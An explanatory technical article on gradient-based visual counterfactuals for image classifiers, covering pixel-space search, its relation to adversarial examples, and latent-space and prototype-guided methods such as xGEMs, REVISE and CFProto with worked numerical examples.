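# Gradient-Based Visual Counterfactuals: Changing an Image Until a Classifier Changes Its Answer

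## What a visual counterfactual is and how gradient descent finds one

A visual counterfactual is a realistic copy of an image, altered slightly so that an image classifier puts it in a different class. For example, if a classifier correctly labels a handwritten 9, a counterfactual for the class 4 is the same digit in the same handwriting with its loop opened at the top, which the classifier labels a 4. The difference between the two images serves as an explanation of the original label. Visual counterfactuals are a branch of *counterfactual explanation*, a technique that explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by showing how the input would have had to differ to change that decision.

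Engineers can use counterfactuals to debug a classifier. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) mentions a self-driving car that mistakes a fire hydrant for a stop sign. A counterfactual shows what the image would need to look like for the classifier to label it "fire hydrant".

The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied this idea to automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. This tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome without requiring them to understand the model. The paper also gave a method for computing such statements,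 which the image methods build on.

### Images, classifiers and datasets

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn), one per pixel, each between 0 and 1. Colour images have three numbers per pixel, so a 256 by 256 image has almost 200,000 numbers. The classifier f is a neural network whose output depends on the input and on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. For every input it returns one probability per class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The *target class* y' is the class we want f to assign to the altered image x'.

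Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. It is usually the first test because it is small and easy to classify. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Researchers typically train a classifier on one attribute and then look for an edit that reverses its answer. ImageNet is much larger, and its most common version has over a million photographs of objects and animals in a thousand classes. Realistic edits are far harder to make on ImageNet than on digits because the backgrounds, poses and lighting vary so much.

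### Descent on the pixels

Training a classifier uses gradient descent to adjust the weights, without changing the images, until the outputs match the labels. Searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same computation, but it adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the weights fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The search therefore needs no new algorithm, but it does need access to the network's internals.

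Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a problem with two opposed terms:

minimise over x', maximise over λ: λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y'. The second measures how far the altered input x' is from the original. The algorithm solves for x' at one value of λ, checks whether the output is close enough to y', and if it is not, raises λ and solves again. The search therefore starts by giving a high relative weight to staying near the original and lowers that weight only as far as necessary.

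Image methods usually write the problem as Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) do in *Clarity*:

loss(f(x'), y') + λ · d(x, x')

The loss here is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. It is large when that probability is near 0 and falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. λ now multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so a larger λ keeps the image closer to the original.

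Each step of the descent moves every pixel a little way against the gradient:

x' ← x' − η · ∇x' [ loss(f(x'), y') + λ · d(x, x') ]

Here ∇x' is the list of derivatives with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. Implementations often clip the result to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues started each run from random values and kept the best of several solutions, because a single descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The image methods generally start from the original image or a compressed code of it.

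The search stops when the target probability reaches a threshold or when the steps run out. Theobald and colleagues use a threshold of 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme in *Counterfactual Training*, with a threshold of 0.5 when they want to measure the smallest change that succeeds. The threshold affects what the result looks like. With two classes, a search that stops at 0.5 ends on the border between them, where a digit can easily pass for either.

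There are three common choices for the distance d. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, |x'1 − x1| + … + |x'n − xn|. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They rank edits differently. Changing one pixel by 0.5 and changing a hundred pixels by 0.05 each both give an L2 distance of 0.5, but the second edit has ten times the L1 distance and a hundred times the L0 distance.

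Wachter and colleagues preferred L1 because minimising it tends to leave most inputs unchanged, and an explanation with two or three changes is easier to follow than one with fifty. They also divided each input's change by that input's typical spread in the data, so that inputs that normally vary more could change more. Image counterfactuals usually use plain L1 or L2. L0 takes only whole-number values, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so it is mostly used to score finished images.

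### A two-pixel example

Consider an image with two pixels and a classifier that computes

p(target) = sigmoid(4·x1 − 4·x2)

The function sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a probability. The target class is, in effect, the set of images whose first pixel is brighter than the second. The original image is (0.3, 0.7), with a score of −1.6 and a target probability of 0.17, so the classifier picks the other class. The step size is 0.05 and λ is 0.

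The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is −4(1 − p) with respect to the first pixel and +4(1 − p) with respect to the second. At the start, these are −3.33 and +3.33. One step therefore brightens the first pixel by 0.05 × 3.33 ≈ 0.17 and darkens the second by the same amount.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Score | p(target) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.60 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
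| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

After two steps the classifier's answer has changed, at an L1 distance of about 0.56. The second step is shorter than the first because the factor (1 − p) shrinks as the target probability grows. The search would end here with a threshold of 0.5, but it would never end with a threshold of 0.99, because the highest target probability any image can reach is 0.98, at (1, 0). This is one reason to cap the number of steps.

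In the same example, λ determines how far the image moves toward the target class. With an L1 penalty, the loss pushes each pixel away from its original value with strength 4(1 − p), and the penalty pushes it back with strength λ. These balance where p = 1 − λ/4. The image settles at a target probability of 0.75 with λ = 1, and at 0.5, exactly on the border, with λ = 2. With λ above 3.33, it never leaves its starting point. On MNIST, Theobald and colleagues had to set λ as low as 0.001 because higher values kept the image from reaching the target class.

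### Why the same search finds noise in real images

In the two-pixel case, the only way to change the answer is to make the first pixel visibly brighter than the second. In a real image, the search can change the answer with smaller pixel changes that produce an *adversarial example*, an altered image that changes the classifier's answer without showing what a person would recognise as the new class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes this method.

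Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose every pixel changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that each change raises the score. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The total change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

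An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with weights of size 0.2 and a change of 0.02 per pixel, the score rises by 784 × 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 3.1. That is enough to lift the target probability from 0.10 to 0.72. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps between black and white, and hardly anyone would notice it. In the two-pixel image, whose weights are twenty times as large, the same change per pixel moves the probability only from 0.17 to 0.19. The contributions of the pixels add up because each pixel changes in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the 784-pixel score by about 0.1.

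The distance penalty does not prevent this, and may even encourage it, because the noise changes the image less than redrawing the digit would. The faint noise in the example has a total L1 distance of about 16. Redrawing a digit means turning dozens of pixels from ink to paper and dozens of others from paper to ink, which can easily produce an L1 distance several times as large.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into a one-step attack, the *fast gradient sign method*, which shifts every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. The attack, with ε at 0.25, raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The added pattern was the best possible one for this classifier, but to a human eye it had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 per pixel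 value, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a deep network.

It is less clear whether linearity is also the right explanation for deep networks. A modern network is typically linear only within patches of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version did not share a patch, and that the path in the adversarial direction crossed significantly more patches than a path in a random direction. This counts against the linear account as a theory of deep networks, but the arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers and the attack still works.

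Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives an explanation that does not depend on linearity. Realistic images occupy a tiny part, called the *data manifold*, of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Training determines the classifier's answers on the manifold but barely constrains them elsewhere. Images of different classes also lie far apart. A search for the closest input with a different answer will therefore probably end in a region that the training data never covered, where the classifier's answers are unreliable.

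Something similar can happen with only three inputs. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes to a law student's grades, entrance-exam score and race that would alter a predicted result. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4. They fixed this by forcing the variable to be 0 or 1. No such simple rule separates a realistic arrangement of 784 pixels from an unrealistic one. Wachter and colleagues warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe the space of natural images.

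Theobald and colleagues tried the plain search on MNIST, with an L1 penalty and a classifier that had some training against adversarial examples. Many of their several dozen attempts produced nothing convincing. In the case they show, the search started from a 5 with 1 as the target and ended in a noisy picture that resembles no digit. A few dozen images don't establish a failure rate, but the result is consistent with *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, in which Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) judge that standard gradient-based searches on pixels are prone to end in adversarial examples.

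### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same computation can produce a counterfactual or an adversarial example, so the difference between them is not obvious. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but named two differences. Work on adversarial examples uses distance measures that favor small changes to many input variables, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

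Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept neither distinction. Some attacks change only one pixel, the most concentrated change possible, and still explain nothing. Other adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so it is odd to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same but differ in what their inputs mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because income means something to the listener, while the redness of one pixel does not.

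Freiesleben disagrees. His main argument is a thought experiment about a perfect classifier, which correctly labels every image that has a true label. A search that starts from a 3 can still find a counterfactual, a similar-looking 9 that the classifier calls a 9, but there are no adversarial examples because nothing can fool this classifier. He concludes that the two are different kinds of object, since an adversarial example must be *misclassified*, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. Against Browne and Swift, he adds that the type of input cannot be what separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because researchers have built adversarial examples from meaningful tabular data and apparently meaningful counterfactuals from raw images.

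A second, lesser difference, he says, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input that changes the answer, while an adversarial example need only lie within a chosen distance ε. He requires the closest input because a more distant one can mislead. Suppose two altered loan applications both succeed, and the only difference between them is that the second also changes the applicant's gender. An applicant who saw only the second would conclude that gender mattered, even though the model ignored it.

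Höltgen and colleagues adopt the first distinction but reject the second as too restrictive, since not every use of counterfactuals requires the closest image, and which image is closest depends heavily on the choice of distance. Their objection is especially strong for images, because on an ordinary classifier the closest image with a different answer is often the original plus faint noise. Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual does not require realism, so under his definitions that image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example.

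The misclassification test also has a gap, because it works only for images that have a true label. Freiesleben accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial examples. The failed 1 that Theobald and colleagues obtained looks like no digit, so it has no true label and falls outside his category. Theobald and colleagues still treat such images as adversarial. Their test, which they credit to him, is to ask an expert whether the new image truly belongs to the target class. If the expert says no, they count the classifier as merely fooled.

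Altmeyer and colleagues explicitly set Freiesleben's criterion aside and distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change. They take intermediate images from a counterfactual search and use them as adversarial examples in training, as long as no single input has moved by more than a small ε. By this criterion, one descent can pass through an adversarial example on its way to a counterfactual. The weakness of a size criterion is that adversarial changes need not be small. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) observe that many are plainly visible. They instead distinguish counterfactuals by their interpretability, meaning that the image looks realistic and is not ambiguous between two classes. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through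 the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

For images, realism is the most useful of these criteria. It rules out both the noisy 1 and the invisible perturbation, and the thought experiment about the perfect classifier is not an objection to it. But nobody has an exact definition of a realistic image, so every method has to use a measurable substitute.

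### The gradient-based family

Theobald and colleagues use the term "gradient-based" for methods that find the counterfactual image by gradient descent, typically by starting from the original and raising the probability of the target class. They list the methods of Joshi and colleagues (2019), Liu and colleagues (2019), Schut and colleagues (2021) and Höltgen and colleagues (2021). They prefer these methods because they are simple and fast, and contrast them with two more elaborate ones. Van Looveren and Klaise pull the image towards a typical example of the target class, and Boreiko and colleagues search inside an l_p ball, using classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. The two groups differ more in complexity than in principle, since Van Looveren and Klaise also minimise a loss that extends the one from Wachter and colleagues.

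Each of the four methods in the family is a way to keep the descent among realistic images. Two of them use a *generative model*, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the *code*, into a realistic image. The descent adjusts the code, and the generative model produces the pixels. The space of all codes is the *latent space*.

Joshi and colleagues mostly use a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. Its encoder compresses an image into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes smoothly spread out, so a point between two known codes usually decodes to a plausible image.

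In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) edit images with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images from random codes, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. GANs tend to produce sharper images than simple VAEs, but many have no encoder, so finding the code that reproduces a given photograph can require a separate optimisation.

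The other two methods change the pixels directly, without a generative model. Schut and colleagues train an *ensemble*, several classifiers for one task whose outputs they average. The classifiers tend to disagree on inputs unlike the training data, so an image that they all confidently assign to the target class is more likely to be realistic. Höltgen and colleagues use a single network and change the image so that its late-layer activations move towards values common among training images of the target class.

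## Joshi et al. and Liu et al. search the latent space of a generative model

A search in latent space is limited to images the generative model can produce. If the model produces only plausible digits or faces, the search can hardly add the faint noise of an adversarial example, because no latent code decodes to an image with that noise.

The objective has the same two parts as the pixel search:

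minimise over z: loss(f(G(z)), y') + λ · c(x, G(z))

G is the generative model, z is the code, and c is a distance between the original image x and the decoded image G(z). The search runs as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the original image to a starting code.
2. The generative model decodes the current code to an image.
3. The classifier computes the class probabilities for this image, which give the loss.
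4. Backpropagation finds the derivative of the objective with respect to the pixels, then continues back through the generative model to the numbers in the code.
5. The code takes a small step against this gradient: z ← z − η · ∇z [ loss(f(G(z)), y') + λ · c(x, G(z)) ].
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the classifier puts the decoded image in the target class.

Both networks keep their weights fixed throughout. The main change from the pixel search is in step 4, where the chain rule gives

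∇z loss = Jᵀ · ∇x' loss

J is a table of derivatives that gives how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. For an MNIST digit with a code of 100 numbers, J has 784 rows and 100 columns. If the gradient on the pixels points towards a pattern of noise that no small change of the code produces, multiplying by Jᵀ removes nearly all of that noise.

### Why the path stays near the data

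In *xGEMs*, Joshi et al. (2018) illustrate the effect with points on a parabola. A generator with a one-number code reproduces the curve, and a linear classifier separates one part of it from the other. Their latent search moves along the curve until it crosses the classifier's boundary. An adversarial search from the same point leaves the curve and can end far from any data.

Some numbers make the difference concrete. Let the curve be x2 = x1², so that G(z) = (z, z²), with codes between −1 and 1. Suppose the classifier computes

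p(target) = sigmoid(4·x1 + 2·x2)

This puts points on the curve in the target class if their codes are positive and in the other class if they are negative. The original is (−0.8, 0.64), with a target probability of 0.13, and λ is 0.

Descent on the two coordinates increases both, the first twice as fast as the second, and reaches the boundary at (−0.42, 0.83). The curve's height at −0.42 is only 0.17. The point has moved 0.43 and is now 0.43 from the nearest point on the curve, so almost all of the movement was away from the data.

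Descent on the code adjusts a single number, z. At z = −0.8 the derivative of G is (1, −1.6), so the derivative of the score with respect to z is 4·1 + 2·(−1.6) = 0.8, and raising z raises the score. The point moves right and down along the curve until it reaches the boundary at (0, 0). Its second coordinate falls because the curve slopes downwards on that side, even though a higher value would increase the score. The result lies on the curve but is 1.02 from the original, more than twice as far as the pixel search moved.

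### xGEMs on digits

Joshi and colleagues' search needs the classifier's gradients, although they call the classifier a black box. In the 2018 objective, λ multiplies the classifier's loss, as it did for Wachter and colleagues. In the 2019 version it multiplies the distance, so values of λ from the two papers are not comparable. The algorithm printed in 2018 adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which must be a mistake, since the aim is to minimise the objective.

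The images produced at each step of the search can be as informative as the last one. On MNIST, Joshi and colleagues used a VAE with a code of 100 numbers. On the way from a 5 to a 7, the classifier first changed its answer to 8, even though the images already looked like 7s to a person. On the way from a 1 to a 2, it labelled a slightly smudged 1 as an 8. On the way from a 7 to a 6, it labelled an image that looks like a 0 as a 6.

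That last image is a plausible digit that the classifier mislabels, so it is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion. A latent search can therefore still produce an image that merely fools the classifier, although the image will usually look realistic.

Joshi and colleagues also used the paths to compare classifiers. They trained two networks of different designs to tell black hair from blond, and ran the search on about 4,000 faces. For each face, they plotted the network's confidence against the distance the image had moved, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The curve's midpoint indicates how far a face can move before the answer changes, and its slope indicates how abruptly it changes. For blond men, the midpoint came at a short distance in both networks, which suggests that both were less confident about this group, a difference that overall accuracy would not reveal.

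### REVISE and credit decisions

A year later, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, presented the search as an algorithm called REVISE. They designed it for *recourse*, meaning changes that a person could make to get a better decision, such as a loan after a refusal. They begin with a constrained problem:

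minimise c(x, x') subject to: f assigns x' to y', and p(x') > γ

Here p(x') measures how common a profile like x' is in the data, and γ is the lowest value they accept. Since nobody knows p exactly, REVISE replaces this constraint with a generative model trained on the same data as the classifier. It also turns the condition on the class into a loss, which leads to the objective given earlier.

Their main test used the records of clients who a classifier predicted would default on their credit. For one client, an earlier method by Ustun and colleagues (2018) recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. For the same client, REVISE with a linear classifier kept marital status the same and changed seven other attributes, including the number of months overdue, which fell from 12 to about 1. REVISE's changes were more realistic but less simple, affecting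 a median of nine attributes, compared with two for the earlier method.

The results were also sometimes inconsistent. With a neural network as the classifier, REVISE gave this client a highest bill of 1,549 over the past six months and a latest bill of 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. Their VAE had learned only roughly which combinations of values occur, and the same weakness can affect images.

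### The hair-colour test

The most informative experiment in the two papers tests whether a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. Joshi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on faces from CelebA. They trained the first on all faces with black or blond hair and the second on only black-haired men and blond women, so gender predicted hair colour perfectly in the second network's training data. On the same validation set, the first network classified 99.3 per cent of the faces correctly and the second 91.6 per cent.

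They then searched for counterfactuals that changed each network's answer from black to blond or from blond to black. Both searches used the same VAE, which was trained on faces without labels. If a network's answer depends only on hair, changing that answer should not change the person's apparent gender. To count the cases where it did, Joshi and colleagues trained a third network to recognise CelebA's two gender labels. Hair colour could also have distorted this count, so they adjusted the third network until its error rates were equal for both hair colours. Its accuracy was then about 99 per cent for each.

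The table gives the share of faces whose apparent gender changed along with the hair-colour answer.

| Original face | Ordinary classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |

The biased network's increase comes from the two groups in its training data. Black-haired men changed toward "blond" tended to become women, and blond women changed toward "black-haired" became men about half the time. Black-haired women hardly ever changed gender, presumably because the network already associated women with blond hair. Joshi and colleagues also noticed that the biased network's counterfactuals changed the background more than the hair.

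The same VAE generated the images for both networks, so it cannot by itself explain why the figure for blond women rose from 5 to 50 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that the method can detect a strong bias. The 45.5 per cent for black-haired men under the ordinary network is harder to interpret. As the 2019 paper notes, most blond people in CelebA's standard training data are women, so the ordinary network may have learned a weaker form of the same bias. But the VAE learned from the same skewed collection, and its codes for blond hair may lie close to its codes for women. The test cannot separate these two causes. The 2019 paper repeats the overall figures of 17 and 43 per cent from 2018, so these are not a second, independent result.

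### Liu et al.: digits, faces and glasses

Liu and colleagues ask for the smallest change that produces the target class:

minimise ‖x − G(z)‖₁ subject to: f assigns G(z) to y'

Descent cannot use this condition directly, because a class label changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. They therefore minimise λ · loss(f(G(z)), y') + ‖x − G(z)‖₁. As in the search by Wachter and colleagues, the aim is to find the smallest λ that still changes the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this by bisection, which tries the midpoint between a value that fails and a value that works, then repeats on whichever half still has one of each at its ends. Ten rounds narrow the range about a thousandfold, but each round requires a complete descent.

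On MNIST, Liu et al. used a GAN with a ten-number latent code and a classifier with 99.1 per cent accuracy. They started from a 9 and searched for other digits. When the target was a 2 or a 6, the image first turned into a 0. They interpret such paths as evidence about both the classifier and the shape of the digit manifold. The detour through 0 probably reflects the GAN more than the classifier, since it depends on which digits have neighbouring codes. When they added the distance penalty to a search from 9 to 7, the path became smoother and the changes smaller.

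For faces, they used AttGAN, an editing network that takes a photograph and a list of attributes, such as hair colour, baldness or glasses, and redraws the person with those attributes. Gradient descent adjusts the attribute values rather than unlabelled numbers in a latent code, so each counterfactual comes with a readable list of changes. The classifier they explained sorted faces into young and old with 91 per cent accuracy.

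AttGAN has its own young/old attribute. A search over all the attributes would probably just adjust that one, producing an older-looking face that tells a user little about the classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore kept that attribute fixed and searched over the other 12. They show three women whom the classifier labelled young, and all three had glasses by the time the label changed to old. They also found that glasses were much more common among people labelled old in the training data, so the classifier had probably learned to treat glasses as a sign of age.

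The three faces suggest this hypothesis, but they don't show how strongly the classifier depends on glasses, because the search also changed other attributes. A more direct test would be to add only glasses to many young faces and count how often the classifier's answer changes. The match with the training data makes the hypothesis more credible than the pictures alone would.

### Finding the starting code of a photograph

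The GAN that Liu and colleagues used on MNIST has no encoder, and they do not explain how they obtained the code for their 9. AttGAN avoids this problem because it takes the photograph as input. Joshi and colleagues suggest BiGANs, which train an encoder alongside the generator.

For a GAN that already exists, researchers use *GAN inversion*, which searches for the code whose image best matches the photograph:

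z0 = the z that minimises ‖h(G(z)) − h(x)‖

The function h can return an image's pixels or its activations in a middle layer of another network. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, matched pixels for MNIST digits and used an existing inversion method, HyperStyle, for larger images. They warn that inversion is not guaranteed to succeed, because the search can stop at a poor local minimum and two different images may have similar activations.

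When the starting code is inexact, the counterfactual contains changes that have nothing to do with the classifier. The total difference from the photograph has two parts:

G(z') − x = [ G(z') − G(z0) ] + [ G(z0) − x ]

The first bracket is the edit made by the search. The second is the reconstruction error, which exists before the search begins. In one of the CelebA examples from Dombrowski and colleagues, the GAN failed to reproduce a person's arm, and in another it altered a detailed background. Someone who compared the final image with the photograph might think the arm or the background had mattered to the classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore show the reconstruction next to the photograph and measure the edit from the reconstruction. A careful user would also check that the classifier gives the photograph and the reconstruction the same label, since otherwise the reconstruction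 has already changed the classifier's answer.

### When latent steps stay on the data manifold

Dombrowski and colleagues also explain mathematically why the latent search works. They mostly use a *normalizing flow*, a generative network that runs in both directions. Its code has as many numbers as the image, and every image has exactly one code. This map between codes and images is smooth in both directions, which makes it a *diffeomorphism*, hence the title of their paper.

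A small step on the code moves the image approximately as follows:

x' ← x' − η · J Jᵀ · ∇x' loss

Without the factor J Jᵀ, this would be ordinary descent on the pixels. The factor removes the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. In the parabola example at z = −0.8, it turns the score's gradient (4, 2) into (0.8, −1.28), which is tangent to the curve.

Their first theorem, which covers flows, assumes that the data fill a layer of thickness δ around the manifold and that the flow's distribution is close to the data's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below some ε smaller than 1. As δ shrinks to zero, the entries of J Jᵀ for directions perpendicular to the manifold also shrink to zero, so the steps stop leading away from it.

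The proof uses the fact that more than 1 − ε of the flow's probability must lie inside the thin layer. Because the flow's codes follow a normal distribution of fixed width, the flow has to squeeze a wide range of codes into a thickness of δ. A code step of ordinary size then moves the image only a tiny distance across the layer, though it can still move the image freely along it.

The code in a VAE or GAN usually has far fewer numbers than the image, so no change to the code can move the image in most directions off the manifold. For the remaining off-manifold directions, a second theorem gives the same result under stronger assumptions, mainly that the generator can reproduce every image on the data manifold. The GAN that could not reproduce the arm does not meet this assumption.

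Both theorems describe the limit of an infinitely thin layer and small steps, so they don't establish how close a particular trained model comes to that limit. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this on a helix in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the distance to the data exactly. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for descent on the coordinates and 0.01 for descent on the flow's code.

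No such calculation is possible for photographs, so they used indirect checks. In one, they passed the counterfactuals to a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier trained separately, because noise that exploits the quirks of one network should rarely work on a different model. The support vector machine assigned the target class to the flow's counterfactuals significantly more often than to adversarial examples. The images also changed in sensible places. A 4 became a 9 when the gap at its top closed, and in chest X-rays that went from "healthy" to "enlarged heart", the central region brightened so that the heart looked bigger.

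Their search is REVISE without the distance term. They argue that distance in pixels is the wrong measure, since slightly rotating a digit changes many pixels but hardly changes the digit itself. The image still stays fairly close to the original because the search starts there and stops once the target probability reaches 0.99. In a comparison on CelebA, restoring the distance term made the counterfactuals more similar to the originals but less effective on the support vector machine, and the search took longer.

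### Objections to using a generator

VAEs often produce blurred images because training with a pixel-by-pixel error favours an average over the possible fine details, which softens sharp edges. Dombrowski and colleagues got sharper digits from a GAN, but with stray pixels. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) kept the VAE but trained it to match the activations of another network instead of the raw pixels. Sharper images do not solve every problem, and Theobald and colleagues consider VAE-based searches limited even on MNIST.

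A second objection is that the search can also change irrelevant parts of the image. Every pixel depends on the code, so a step that lightens the hair can also alter the background or the face. Rodríguez and colleagues criticise xGEMs for this. They overstate the case when they add that nothing in it keeps the result similar to the original, because the xGEMs objective includes a distance term. However, that term does not limit how many attributes change. Their method, DiVE, trains the VAE so that each number in the code controls roughly one attribute. It then penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the code, which encourages the search to alter only a few of those numbers.

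Rodríguez and colleagues also object that many counterfactuals are trivial. When the classifier detects smiles, the search usually adds or removes a smile, which doesn't reveal hidden biases. Liu and colleagues had dealt with this by holding the young/old attribute fixed, but that requires an editor with labelled attributes. DiVE, which needs no labels, estimates which numbers in the code affect the classifier most and freezes them, so the search has to change the answer in some other way. It also produces several counterfactuals for each image and pushes them to differ from one another.

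Training a generator takes a lot of computation, and for complicated images it can be harder than training the classifier. However, one generator can be used with many classifiers, as in the hair-colour test, and Dombrowski and colleagues used a ready-made one for faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* instead describes a GAN that learns to draw a series of images that gradually move from one class to the other. The GAN's training uses the classifier, so a new classifier requires a new GAN, but the trained GAN makes counterfactuals without any search.

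The most serious objection is that the generator determines much of what the viewer sees. In the experiment with large faces, Dombrowski and colleagues reduced each image to 64 by 64 pixels before passing it to the classifier. The finished picture had 256 times as many pixels as the classifier's input, so almost all the fine detail in the skin and hair came from the generator alone. A viewer cannot tell which details affected the classifier's answer.

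If a classifier also relies on a faint texture or a small mark that the generator cannot draw, no latent search will reveal it. A flow avoids this problem because it can represent every image exactly, but each of its layers must be as large as the image. This takes so much memory that Dombrowski and colleagues used GANs for their largest pictures.

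## Van Looveren and Klaise pull the image towards a class prototype

In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) change the pixels directly, which avoids the limits of a generator. They use an encoder only to measure how close the altered image is to typical images of another class. The altered image doesn't pass through a decoder, so it contains no reconstruction error.

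Their loss has five terms:

L = c · Lpred + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + LAE + Lproto

Here δ = x' − x is the change to the image.

### What each term prevents

The prediction term keeps the search from leaving the classifier's answer unchanged:

Lpred = max( p_original(x') − p_other(x'), −κ )

p_original is the probability of the original class, and p_other is the highest probability of any other class. If the classifier gives a digit 0.90 for 9 and 0.08 for 4, the term is 0.82. It falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. With κ = 0, the value used in the experiments, it falls no further. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a more confident answer, whereas this term stops pushing at the border. It also names no target class, so any other answer will do.

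The L1 distance again limits how many pixels change, and the squared L2 distance discourages large changes to single pixels, since doubling a pixel's change quadruples its contribution to that distance.

The fourth term penalises images unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, which resembles a VAE but only learns to reproduce its input:

LAE = γ · ‖x' − AE(x')‖₂²

An autoencoder trained on digits reproduces digits well and noise badly, so noise raises this term. Both this term and the prediction term come from an earlier method by Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018).

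The autoencoder term has a gap, because it accepts a realistic digit of any class. In one example, a search with the first four terms turned a 5 into an image that the classifier called a 3. The image still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder reproduced it as a clear 5. The fifth term closes this gap by pulling the image's code towards a *prototype*, an average code for the new class:

Lproto = θ · ‖ENC(x') − proto‖₂²

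ENC is the encoder half of the autoencoder. With this term added, the same 5 became a recognisable 6, but the change to the image was larger.

### How the method chooses a prototype

1. The classifier labels a sample of training images. The method uses these labels, even where they are wrong.
2. The encoder computes a code for each image in the sample and for the original.
3. In every class except the original's, the method finds the K images whose codes are closest to the original's code and averages those codes.
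4. The class with the nearest average becomes the target class, and its average becomes the prototype.

The prototype therefore depends on the original image. A slanted 9 should get a prototype built mostly from slanted 4s. The average is a natural choice because it minimizes the total squared distance to the K codes.

Van Looveren and Klaise tried K at 2, 5, 20 and the whole class. Realism improved at first as K grew, because the nearest few images of another class tend to lie close to the border. It got worse when they averaged the whole class, which includes images that resemble unrelated classes. Yet the whole class is the documented default in *CFProto*, the implementation from Seldon, where both worked. Users can also choose the target class, for example a 7 for an original 9 whose nearest prototype is a 4.

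### The optimiser

The L1 term has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −β to +β. Ordinary gradient descent tends to step back and forth across the kink, so few pixels end up exactly unchanged. Van Looveren and Klaise instead use FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each step descends on the other four terms, with momentum from earlier steps, and then sets any pixel change smaller than β to zero.

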